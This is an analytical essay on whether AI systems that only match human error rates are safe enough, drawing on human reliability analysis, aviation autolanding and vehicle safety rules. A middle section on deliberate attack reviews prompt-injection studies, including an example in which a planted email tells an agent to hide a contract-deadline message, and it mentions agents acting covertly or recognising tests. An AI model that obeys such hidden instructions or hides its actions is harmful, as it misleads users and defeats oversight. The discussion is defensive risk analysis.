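Limited evidence suggests that people's errors overlap less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from the GPT-4o generation, and cites earlier work that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The gap is probably exaggerated. Spiro measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so when something unforeseeable happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction. The human figure also comes from a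 separate study.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because people and models judged the same 3,957 items, for example deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The correlation between the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, was 0.60. The correlation between either model's errors and those of a panel of three people was 0.41. The people were paid online raters, not trained operators, and Shi and colleagues did not report how much one person's errors overlapped with another's.

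### What a person and an AI system miss together

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, using both could be safer than using either. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues this for laboratory safety, in reply to a study that judged AI models unsafe because they identified less than 70% of hazards. If a person finds 80% of the hazards and an AI system finds 70%, and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

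$$0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$$

The person alone would miss 20% of the hazards, and adding a less capable AI system would cut that by 70%, to 6%. For a tired person who finds only half the hazards, the share missed would fall further, from 50% to 15%.

The gain shrinks as the misses overlap. If *φ* is the correlation between the two sets of misses, the share that both miss becomes

$$0.06 + \varphi\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 0.06 + 0.18\varphi$$

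| How the misses overlap | Correlation | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −0.33 | 0% |
| As much as chance would produce | 0 | 6% |
| Slightly more than chance | 0.2 | 10% |
| As much as in Shi and colleagues' data | 0.41 | 14% |
| The AI system misses everything the person misses | 0.76 | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.41, the AI system removes about a third of the missed hazards instead of 70%. Errors also overlapped in Shi and colleagues' results, where the panel and Claude Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a threat-detection test on which people and AI made almost entirely different errors. People were better at spotting social engineering, such as a chatbot steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address.

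Radpour's calculation also assumes that a hazard counts as found if either party notices it. This suits a list of hazards if false alarms are few, because the team can investigate every item. It suits a diagnosis less well, because the person and the AI system may give different answers and someone has to choose between them. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing, most of them based on how confident each side was. Even the best rule in each set-up was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the more accurate of the two.

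Working with an AI system can itself make a person's errors overlap more with the system's. When Shi and colleagues' raters saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, they were right on only 21% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 37% for raters without help. They did better than unaided raters on the questions the model got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Radpour regards uncritical deference to wrong AI answers as the most dangerous case. If deference reduced the laboratory worker's catches by the same proportion as it reduced the raters' correct answers, the pair would miss about 17% of hazards instead of 6%.

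A simple precaution is to have the person record a judgment before seeing the AI system's. Instructing the model to think differently from people seems less promising. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes attempts to make models predict and correct human errors, argue against the human view, or use different information. The models' forecasting errors nearly always remained positively correlated with people's.

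Radpour's argument supports adding an AI system, which is a different decision from replacing the person. A system that finds 70% of hazards fails a parity target of 80%, but it can still make the laboratory safer by catching hazards the person misses. A system that finds 85% meets the target, but working alone it misses 15% of hazards. That is slightly more than the person and the weaker system would both miss if their errors had a correlation of 0.41.

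To measure how much two parties' errors overlap, a plant can collect cases that one party gets wrong and give them to the other without revealing the first answer. At an error rate of one in a thousand, collecting a hundred such cases would take around 100,000 trials, so the plant would have to start with difficult cases and assume that the overlap is similar on routine ones.

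## Deliberate attack and deliberate misconduct

In the 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, Swain and Guttmann exclude malevolent behaviour and limit their figures to people "who intend to do the correct thing but sometimes fail". They also list plant security among the tasks they had not studied. An HEP for leaving a valve shut therefore applies to a trained technician who means to reopen it and whose work order has not been forged.

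The exclusion does not cover well-meant rule-breaking, which Swain and Guttmann count as error. In one of their examples, staff deliberately loosen equipment settings because managers have punished them for shutting the reactor down unnecessarily. In another, an impatient operator vents slightly radioactive gas instead of waiting for the automatic system. James Reason similarly writes in *The Human Contribution* that people who violate procedures usually intend the violation but not the bad outcome, unless they are terrorists or saboteurs.

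The sixth premise of the replacement argument is that the AI system introduces no kind of failure that the human error probability leaves out. That probability leaves out sabotage and deception even for people, so the premise should be judged by whether the AI system is more exposed to them than the technician was.

### What an attacker changes

An HEP is an average over the situations that normally arise. If situation *s* occurs with probability $P(s)$ and the operator errs in it with probability $e(s)$, then

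$$\text{ordinary error rate} = \sum_s P(s)\,e(s)$$

An attacker who can choose the situation will choose the one with the largest $e(s)$. Suppose an AI system always leaves the valve shut when the work order contains a certain odd phrase, and makes no other errors. If the phrase appears by chance in 1 of every 1,000 orders, the system's error rate is 0.001, the same as the technician's. But anyone who learns the phrase can make the system fail every time, at every plant that runs a copy. If the phrase appears in only one order in a million, the system will do even better in tests, but the attack will still work every time.

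The best-studied attack of this kind on AI agents is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to look for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

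Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. When the researchers reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models against the same model, at least half worked again. For Opus 4.5, an attack that had worked once was therefore at least 100 times as likely to succeed as an average attempt.

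Attackers could also reuse attacks on other models. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### How often trained staff fall for phishing

People also fail far more often when someone sets out to deceive them. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of a large Californian healthcare organisation. Each employee received one email a month, and clicking its link counted as a failure. The organisation required annual security training, and on average 84% of employees were up to date with it.

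| Subject of the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Document to sign | 9.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

Even the least effective email had a failure rate of 1.8%, which is 18 times the familiar one in a thousand. The most effective had a rate of about 30%, or about 300 times that figure. The average across all ten emails in the study was about 12.7%. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% by the end.

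Training made little difference. The organisation randomly assigned employees to receive one of four kinds of training immediately after a click, or none. The trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's, and employees who had recently taken the annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The choice of email mattered much more. A Black Hat conference talk on the research, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, includes the line "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" A plant that wanted a low human failure rate could get one by sending staff unconvincing emails.

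### How often AI agents obey hidden instructions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a 2025 competition in which people attacked 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. On a selected set of attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten queries.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better, at least in some settings. The table draws on The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a VentureBeat report about Opus 4.6, and Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Most of the figures come from reports by Anthropic, which develops Opus. Only the last two rows use the same test.

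| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

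Added safeguards lowered the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 to 57.1%. The same model went from no failures to failing more than half the time, depending on what it was connected to. A single injection rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would fail in a plant that used it differently.

Repeated attempts also show that weaknesses are unevenly spread. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that some targets resisted repeated attempts while others failed quickly. Plant managers need to know which of their own tasks are that vulnerable.

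Comparable figures are hard to find for many models. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and found prompt-injection results for four settings from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and none from Google. A developer that tests more settings has more chances to report a poor result, so a short report is not evidence that a model resists attack.

Results with no failures also need careful interpretation. Opus 5 had no failures as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate, but it assumes that future cases resemble those in the test, and an attacker will look for one that doesn't. Willison (2026) discusses another exercise, in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. For ordinary errors, 6,000 trials without a failure would support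 a rate below 0.0005, half the usual human figure. Willison still advises against using AI where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

### Why the rates are not on one scale

Comparing phishing rates with injection rates is a poor way to judge whether people or AI systems are more reliable, because the result depends on which email and model are compared. With the vacation email and Opus 5, the AI system looks 154 times more reliable (a 0.2% injection rate against a 30.8% phishing rate). With the password email and GPT 5.6 Sol, people look more reliable (a 1.8% phishing rate against a 3.1% injection rate).

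An employee failed by clicking a link, which is often only the first step of an attack, whereas an agent in the 2026 competition usually failed only if it completed the harmful action and hid it. Counting clicks therefore makes people look worse than they would if only completed attacks counted.

The attackers also had different advantages. Thousands of people received the same phishing emails, with no tailoring to the individual. People competing for a prize could read the agent's whole conversation before writing an attack and try again if it failed. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

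Attack success rates also depend on which attempts are counted. Competitors' rates include many clumsy attempts. When the researchers instead used 2,679 attacks that had already beaten at least one model, the success rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5% against Opus 4.5 and from 8.5% to 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the models were unchanged. Exposure also differs between AI systems and people. An agent may read thousands of outside documents a day, and an attacker can practise on a private copy that keeps no record of failed attempts and alerts nobody, whereas a technician who receives fifteen strange work orders will probably report them.

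None of these studies gave a person and an AI system the same job and hired testers to attack each, which a plant could do to get a fairer comparison. The testers would have equal time and equal knowledge of each target, and an attack would count as successful only if it got a particular valve closed.

### Disloyal people and misbehaving agents

To manage the risk of sabotage, employers vet people before giving them access, divide dangerous jobs so that nobody can do them alone, and rely on the law to deter and punish, rather than using an HEP. All three measures are harder to apply to an AI system.

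Dividing duties between two employees helps prevent misconduct because they are unlikely to share a harmful intention unless one recruits the other. Two copies of a model are likely to share any bad disposition, just as they share ordinary errors, so requiring both to approve an action adds little protection. The law can punish the company that built or installed the system, but a threat of prison probably would not deter the system itself.

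The nearest equivalent to vetting is testing before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with harmful aims or tendencies, by considering what they could do covertly, how likely they are to have such tendencies, and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Its main claims use terms such as "very unlikely" instead of a human rate. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Employers face the same problem when applicants are on their best behaviour at an interview, but they can also check what applicants did in earlier jobs.

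In incidents disclosed in 2026, AI agents took harmful actions as steps toward a goal, rather than as slips. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

A human base rate for misconduct probably could not serve as the missing benchmark for sabotage. Successful saboteurs may never be counted, and it is unclear what counts as one opportunity for sabotage, since a technician could commit it at almost any moment of a shift. The rate would also reflect the vetting, supervision and penalties that employees face, which would not apply to an AI system in the same form. Even an exact rate would be hard to test against. If it were one act per 100,000 employee-years (an invented figure), the 3/*n* rule would require 300,000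 simulated years without an incident, and a system that detected the simulation could behave well throughout.

A benchmark is more plausible for ordinary rule-breaking, because plant managers can observe how often people skip procedures or sign for checks they have not made. The diesel generator example includes such a figure, a 0.05 probability of ignoring a written procedure. Testers could measure how often an AI system skips a required check or reports one it never made, without determining what the system intended.

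Such a figure would cover only the violations somebody had thought to look for, and an AI system with wide access could commit many others. An agent with the plant's passwords might switch off an alarm to finish a job faster, whereas a technician who takes a shortcut can reach only a few valves.

### Tasks that outsiders cannot reach

Many operators' tasks involve no input from outsiders. A technician can reopen a valve without reading email from the public, and so can a machine. If the machine reads only the plant's own sensors, an attacker must first get into the plant or its network, and could then deceive a human operator with false readings too. The result for Opus 4.6 on a restricted coding task gives this argument some support, since none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

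But a task can be more open to attack than it looks. Work orders may contain text that a contractor typed, manuals and software updates come from suppliers, and an employee with a grudge already has access.

Where some outside text does get in, a rough calculation shows how much attack the plant could tolerate. Suppose an AI system's ordinary error rate is 0.0005 and the human figure is 0.001. If a share *a* of work orders contains an attack, and attacks succeed with probability *q*, the system still meets the figure as long as

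$$(1-a) \times 0.0005 + a\,q \le 0.001$$

With GPT 5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1%, up to one order in 60 could contain an attack. With Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, up to one in three could. This calculation makes the machine look safer than it is, because a slip may leave any valve shut, whereas an attacker will choose the valve that matters and keep trying.

Keeping outsiders out does not prevent misconduct by the system itself, so its outputs must also be limited, as in Bye's proposal for confinement. The sixth premise is reasonable for a controller that takes readings from protected sensors, can move only one valve, runs a fixed version of its software, and is backed by a conventional safety system it cannot switch off. The worst it can do is put the valve in the wrong position, which the plant's risk assessment already covers for the technician. The premise fails for an agent that reads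 contractors' documents and can send commands across the plant, however rarely it makes ordinary mistakes.

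## Whether being no worse than a person is good enough

Suppose the first six premises of the replacement argument hold, so that a machine that reopens valves leaves the plant exactly as dangerous as the technicians did. The seventh premise is that this is good enough. Regulators have faced the same question for trains, aircraft and cars, and they haven't all reached the same answer.

### Four rules for acceptable risk

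French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires the total risk of a new transport system to be no higher than that of an equivalent existing one. This parity target applies to the whole system rather than a single task, so designers may accept more risk in one part if they reduce it elsewhere.

British employers have a different duty, to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an owner may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Under this rule, being as safe as the old system is no defence if a cheap improvement is available.

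A third approach is to set a maximum risk of death. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes one such rule. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year for children aged 5 to 15. A new system may add no more than 5% to that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggests a looser limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, and expects employers to apply ALARP below it.

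The fourth rule comes from the ethics commission on automated driving that Germany's transport ministry set up. In 2017 the commission concluded that the state should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a condition it called a positive balance of risks.

To see how the rules differ, suppose the technicians' work exposes each of the plant's neighbours to a 2 in 100,000 chance of death each year (an invented, high figure). The machine would expose them to the same risk, but a cheap position sensor would cut it by three quarters.

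| Rule | Decision on the machine without the sensor |
|---|---|
| At least as good as the existing system | Accept |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fit the sensor first |
| At most 1 in 100,000 a year | Reject, and reject the technicians too |
| Positive balance of risks | Reject, because the machine is no better than the people |

The seventh premise is true only under the first rule. With the sensor fitted, the risk is 0.5 in 100,000 and the machine passes all four rules.

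### What British regulators required of automatic landing

Automatic landing is the closest precedent for giving a skilled operator's task to a machine. In *The development of Automatic Landing*, Easson, a former member of Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit, dates the first demonstration of the full system to July 1950. In December 1962 the aviation minister told Parliament that the unit's system had made over 10,000 safe landings (Hansard, 1962).

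Older airworthiness rules specified what designers had to build. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes one that begins "Chain sprockets shall be guarded". Nobody could write such rules for an automatic landing system with so many connected parts, so the authorities set a level of safety and left designers to show that they had met it. The Air Registration Board, which set Britain's airworthiness standards, published its first requirements in a paper of November 1961 (listed among the sources in Tait, 1994, *Reliability, safety and civil aviation*). Mayes (1968), in *Autolanding and Safety*, reports that the requirements were still only technical notes and working drafts because the board was reluctant to invent arbitrary rules for something so new.

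*Avionics Requirements for All Weather Landing of Advanced SST's* (Osder, 1967), an American study for NASA, gives the board's position as two figures. The first is a parity rule: the landing accident rate was not to increase, which the board expressed as one accident in a million landings. This wording implies that the board attributed that rate to existing landings by human pilots. The second figure is ten times stricter, since designers were to aim for no more than one failure of the automatic system in ten million landings.

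The two figures measure different things, so the stricter one didn't require the machine to land ten times more safely than a pilot. It covers only failures of the automatic system, whereas landing accidents also result from gusts, wet runways and faulty radio beams. If every system failure caused a crash, those crashes would account for a tenth of the permitted accidents, leaving nine tenths for all other causes. The board probably chose a factor of ten for this reason, holding the whole operation to the human record and allowing the machine a small share of the accidents.

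The human record also came from an easier task, because pilots normally landed with the runway in sight and diverted to another airport in thick fog. Comparing the machine with pilots trying to land blind would have set a very lenient target. The board instead wanted passengers landing in fog to be as safe as passengers on any other landing. Anyone setting a target for an AI system faces the same choice if the system will do something that people do badly or not at all.

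### How designers could show one failure in ten million

By the 3/*n* rule, showing a failure rate below one in ten million takes 30 million landings without a failure. The 10,000 landings of 1962 could support a bound of about 3 in 10,000 at best, which is 300 times the permitted accident rate. Easson reports that the Trident airliner had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service by 1980. Even if none of 50,000 landings had failed, the bound would be 6 in 100,000.

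In March 1963, The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners* reported no known serious accident in "hundreds of thousands" of experimental fog landings and complained that some airlines still hesitated. If there had been 300,000 landings, the upper bound on the accident rate was one in 100,000, ten times the human rate. The landings alone therefore couldn't show that the system was safe enough, even though the airlines had no evidence that it was dangerous.

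Designers made up the difference with redundancy. The Trident's system had three channels with no common elements, and if one channel disagreed with the others, the system could detect this and cut it out. If each channel fails independently with probability *p* per landing, the chance that at least two fail is about

$$3p^2 = 10^{-7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.00018$$

Each channel could therefore fail once in about 5,500 landings, a rate that engineers could test. If three channels each failed once in a thousand landings, two or more would fail on the same landing only about three times in a million. The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, so it would not work for three copies of one AI model.

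European regulators still rely mainly on analysis. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) limits the average probability of touching down too early, too late or too far to one side to one in a million. For banking so steeply that a wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels, the limit is one in ten million. Manufacturers typically make about 100 real landings to check that their simulation is valid. If none failed, those landings alone would show only that the failure rate was below 3%.

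EASA also limits how badly the system may perform in the worst conditions. When one variable, such as the aircraft's weight, is at its most unfavourable value, most of the permitted probabilities are ten times the average ones. A parity target sets no such limit. In the earlier invented example, the person and the machine both erred in one job in a thousand on average, so a worst-case limit of ten times the average would be 0.01. The person would just meet it, with an error rate of 0.01 at the end of a long shift, but the machine would fail, because its error rate was 0.018 when the equipment was in an unfamiliar state.

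### What the caution cost

Airlines introduced automatic landing in stages. According to Hansard (1964), the government planned for passenger flights to use it from 1967, but only in adequate visibility, and for blind landings to follow by 1969 once there was enough experience. The full process took longer than planned. Easson dates the Trident's first automatic landing to 1965, and its approvals for progressively worse visibility to 1968, 1972 and 1975. In the early stages the pilots could see the runway and take over, so the airline could gather experience without relying on the machine alone to keep passengers safe.

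Some people in the industry thought that delaying automatic landing was itself dangerous. Osder points out that approach and landing was the most hazardous part of a flight, and that inaccurate approaches contributed to more approach and landing accidents than anything else. Automatic guidance might have prevented most of them. One safety planner listed automatic landing as urgent, while the people planning its introduction hesitated for fear of making flying less safe. *Automatic Landing* (Majendie, 1963), written at the company that made the Trident's system, also presents it as a way to improve safety.

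If pilots crashed once in a million landings and the machine would have crashed once in ten million, waiting would have led to nine extra accidents for every ten million landings that pilots went on making. But nobody knew the machine's accident rate, and the trials were far too small to measure it.

A strict standard can also put a useful system out of use. The VC10 airliner made 3,500 automatic landings before its operator curtailed them in 1974 for economic reasons. An avionics engineer recalls, in the same discussion as Easson's account, that the VC10 had four sets of equipment for each function. The crew could use the system in thick fog only when all four were working, which was rare. Osder had noticed the general problem in 1967, when monitoring devices were often more complex than the equipment they monitored, so designers made systems safer but less reliable.

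### Aviation's one in a billion

The most famous number in aircraft safety is much smaller than anything in the rules for automatic landing. A failure condition that would be catastrophic, such as an unrecoverable loss of control, may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Vincent explains where this comes from. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or four per ten million hours. The authorities wanted an improvement and set an objective of one per ten million. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident:

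$$\frac{10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

The limit for all system failures together was therefore only four times stricter than the record. Another common account of the derivation starts from one serious accident per million hours, which makes the limit equal to the record. Most of the difference between one in a million and one in a billion comes from dividing the permitted risk among causes.

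An HEP applies to one action and the aviation limit to one hour of flight, so the aviation limit can't be called a million times stricter than an HEP of one in a thousand. The aviation scheme does, however, tie the permitted failure rate to the harm a failure would cause, which a parity target does not. Vincent notes that the European rules for electric air taxis permit a minor failure once in a thousand hours. If a function fails at that rate and its failure would be catastrophic, the designer has to add protection, for example two further barriers that each fail one time in a thousand, independently of the function and of each other.

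Aviation also shows how a target based on the record goes out of date. Brooker, of Cranfield University, argues that the industry set many of its targets decades ago and never revised them as flying became safer, and that updating them would make some significantly stricter. The 1983 handbook figures for nuclear operators may be out of date in the same way.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the country's roads should be safer with them than without them. The "careful and competent" wording resembles the British test for careless driving, under which it is an offence to drive worse than a competent and careful driver would. The Act therefore starts from how people ought to drive rather than from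 ordinary crash rates.

Nobody has a reliable crash rate for careful and competent drivers, but an invented example shows how much the choice of benchmark could matter. Suppose everyone drives the same distance and a fifth of drivers have 60% of the crashes. The other four fifths have the remaining 40%, so their crash rate is half the average. A car that matched the average driver would crash twice as often as most of the people it replaced.

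The United Nations has set requirements for particular situations instead of an overall rate. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and requires that they not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For some situations, such as another car cutting in, the regulation includes a model of a skilled driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking hard. The system must avoid any collision that this driver could avoid, but it is allowed to crash where the driver would.

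Testing an automated car against a model of a careful driver works well for situations the regulators have thought of. A developer can test how the car responds to another vehicle cutting in at many speeds and distances, and a failure is clear. The method is less useful for catching mistakes that no careful driver would make, because the test contains only situations that are difficult for people. A nuclear regulator could write similar tests for control rooms, but it would first need a defensible model of what a competent operator does when gauge readings are misleading.

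A footnote to the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, gives one death in ten million hours of operation as a possible criterion for putting a vehicle on the market, based on current accident data. Manufacturers may use other measures. Showing through driving alone that a vehicle meets the footnote's criterion would take 30 million hours without a death.

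### Targets for driverless trains

On railways, the choice of human benchmark greatly changes the target. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) considers the three ways developers can justify a new system's risk in the European Union. They can follow an accepted code of practice, but none exists for safety-critical machine learning. They can compare the system with a similar one already in use, but driverless metros are too different because they run on protected tracks. The remaining option is to estimate the risk explicitly.

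A human driver is the obvious similar system for a train that has to watch the track itself. Thomas and Conrad call it simplistic to assume that a driver makes one error per thousand hours. They contrast this with a recent finding that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. The second figure makes drivers look far less reliable, but much of it must reflect how long a train takes to stop rather than driver error. A camera system on the same train would face the same limit.

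The German research project safe.trAIn chose a target that doesn't depend on either figure. Its perception system may fail on 1% of the occasions when it is needed. Whether this is stricter than one error in a thousand hours depends on how often something is on the track:

| Occasions when the system is needed | Failures per hour at 1% | Compared with 1 in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | 0.00001 | 100 times stricter |
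| Once in 10 hours | 0.001 | The same |
| Ten times an hour | 0.1 | 100 times more lenient |

A standards group in Germany is now working on how to describe human performance in driving trains. Thomas and Conrad also doubt that a machine-learning component can reach high safety levels on its own. They recommend pairing it with conventional components or with a second, dissimilar learning system. The Trident's designers similarly relied on several channels instead of a single, nearly perfect one.

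### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it, reviews the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

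Meeting the thresholds gives the state weaker evidence of reliability than it might seem to. After 100 prescriptions without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3%. After 500 it is 0.6%, still six times the familiar figure of one in a thousand. If the physicians find one error in the 500, the upper bound is about 0.95%. These bounds hold only if the reviewing physician notices every mistake, but some bad reactions will appear only after the review.

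The pilot is still sensible, because most of its safety comes from the short list of drugs the system can prescribe. The wrong acne cream seldom does lasting damage, so an error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable for acne, though it would be much less tolerable for blood thinners. Five hundred error-free acne prescriptions would be a poor reason to let the system prescribe other drugs, even if its error rate were the same for them.

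### Why plants tolerate the human figure

Engineers have their own objection to parity. Kelly and Boring point out that people are less reliable than typical hardware, so designers surround them with alarms, interlocks, checklists and second checkers. These protections make an HEP of one in a thousand tolerable. If a machine with the same error rate takes over and the plant then removes the protections, that rate is no longer tolerable.

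If the plant removes some safeguards, the error rate it can accept from the machine falls in proportion to what those safeguards used to miss:

$$\text{acceptable machine error rate} = \text{HEP} \times P(\text{removed safeguards all miss the error})$$

Suppose a technician leaves a valve shut by mistake once in a thousand jobs, a colleague misses one in ten of these errors, and a later flow test misses one in twenty of the errors the colleague missed. The valve then stays shut in 5 of every million jobs.

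| Safeguards the plant keeps | Highest machine error rate for the same risk | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague and flow test | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| Flow test only | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| Neither | 0.000005 | 600,000 |

A machine that matched the human error probability but worked without either safeguard would leave the valve shut 200 times as often as before. Plant owners would be tempted to run it that way, because a second person's wages may be most of what automation saves.

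The designers of automatic landing systems made the same trade-off. In the development programme Osder describes for the DC-9 airliner, the system could keep working after more than four fifths of possible failures. After the rest, the pilot might have to take over close to the ground, using a separate instrument display. The Trident's designers didn't rely on the pilot to take over below 100 feet and used three channels instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) generalizes the principle. It proposes four categories of automation, based on which tasks the machine does and how fully it does them, and the category helps determine how reliable the machine has to be.

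This objection applies only if the plant removes a safeguard or the fourth premise fails, so it does not refute parity itself. It rules out taking an error probability that was tolerable in one arrangement and using it in another. GAMAB avoids this mistake because it applies to the whole system, including the safeguards.

A simpler engineering argument also supports a stricter standard. An engineer can often make a machine ten times more reliable by fitting a better part, but nobody can do this for a technician. Where the improvement costs little, it would be negligent to stop at the human figure merely because it was the target, and ALARP would require the engineer to continue.

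### What delay costs

The best argument for a lenient standard is that people die during the wait for a better machine. In *The Enemy of Good*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled American road deaths under many assumptions. They compared allowing automated cars onto the market when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, the earlier introduction saved more lives in every case they explored, and in many cases over half a million more.

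If human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths in a year and machines driving in their place would cause 500, a rule that machines must be five times safer than people would keep the machines off the road and result in 500 more deaths that year. Anyone who defends this rule has to explain why deaths caused by people should count for less than deaths caused by machines.

But this argument supports accepting a machine that is somewhat better than people, while the seventh premise concerns one that is merely no worse. If the machine is exactly as safe as people, delaying its use causes no extra deaths. Delay may still cost money, and it may slow the machine's improvement if the developers can only learn from real use. Kalra and Groves's cars were safer than human drivers from the start and became safer still. The argument also does not carry over easily to nuclear power, where operators' errors seldom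 hurt anyone and a year's delay in replacing them would change the number of deaths very little.

A machine that only matches the average person could still improve safety considerably if the people who make the most errors used it. In the invented example of the drivers, a fifth of them have 60% of the crashes, which is three times the average rate. If only those drivers switched to a car with the average rate, their crashes would fall from 60% to 20% of the original total, so total crashes would fall by 40%. If everyone switched, crashes wouldn't fall at all. The same might be true of a hospital that gave a diagnostic system to its weakest readers and left the best ones alone, although few hospitals would find it easy to tell the two groups apart.

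### How much safer people want machines to be

Survey respondents generally want AI systems to be safer than people. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept traffic risks of various frequencies. Some were asked about self-driving cars and others about cars with human drivers. The researchers then matched the risks that equal shares of each group would accept. To be as tolerable as human driving, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about one hundredth of the current one.

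Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three experiments with 4,566 participants to find out why people demand such extreme safety from self-driving cars. They attribute the demands partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average, which makes a car as safe as the average driver seem less safe than driving themselves. These attitudes were hard to change, and the researchers worry about them delaying cars that could save lives.

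The second belief can be correct. Half of all drivers are better than the median by definition, and when a small group has most of the crashes, far more than half are better than the mean. In the invented example, 80% of drivers would be right to think that they crash less than average, and a car that only matched the average would double their risk. If one of these drivers wants a car at least twice as safe as the average, they are asking only that it be no worse than their own driving. This explains a demand for a car twice as safe as the average, but hardly one for a car a hundred times as safe.

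People's questionnaire answers about tiny probabilities are also a weak guide to what they will tolerate. Passengers now routinely use Waymo's driverless taxis, but the taxis have under a fifth of the human rate of injury crashes, so they meet even the criterion of being four to five times as safe as a human driver. Their popularity therefore doesn't show whether the public would accept a car only slightly safer than a human driver.

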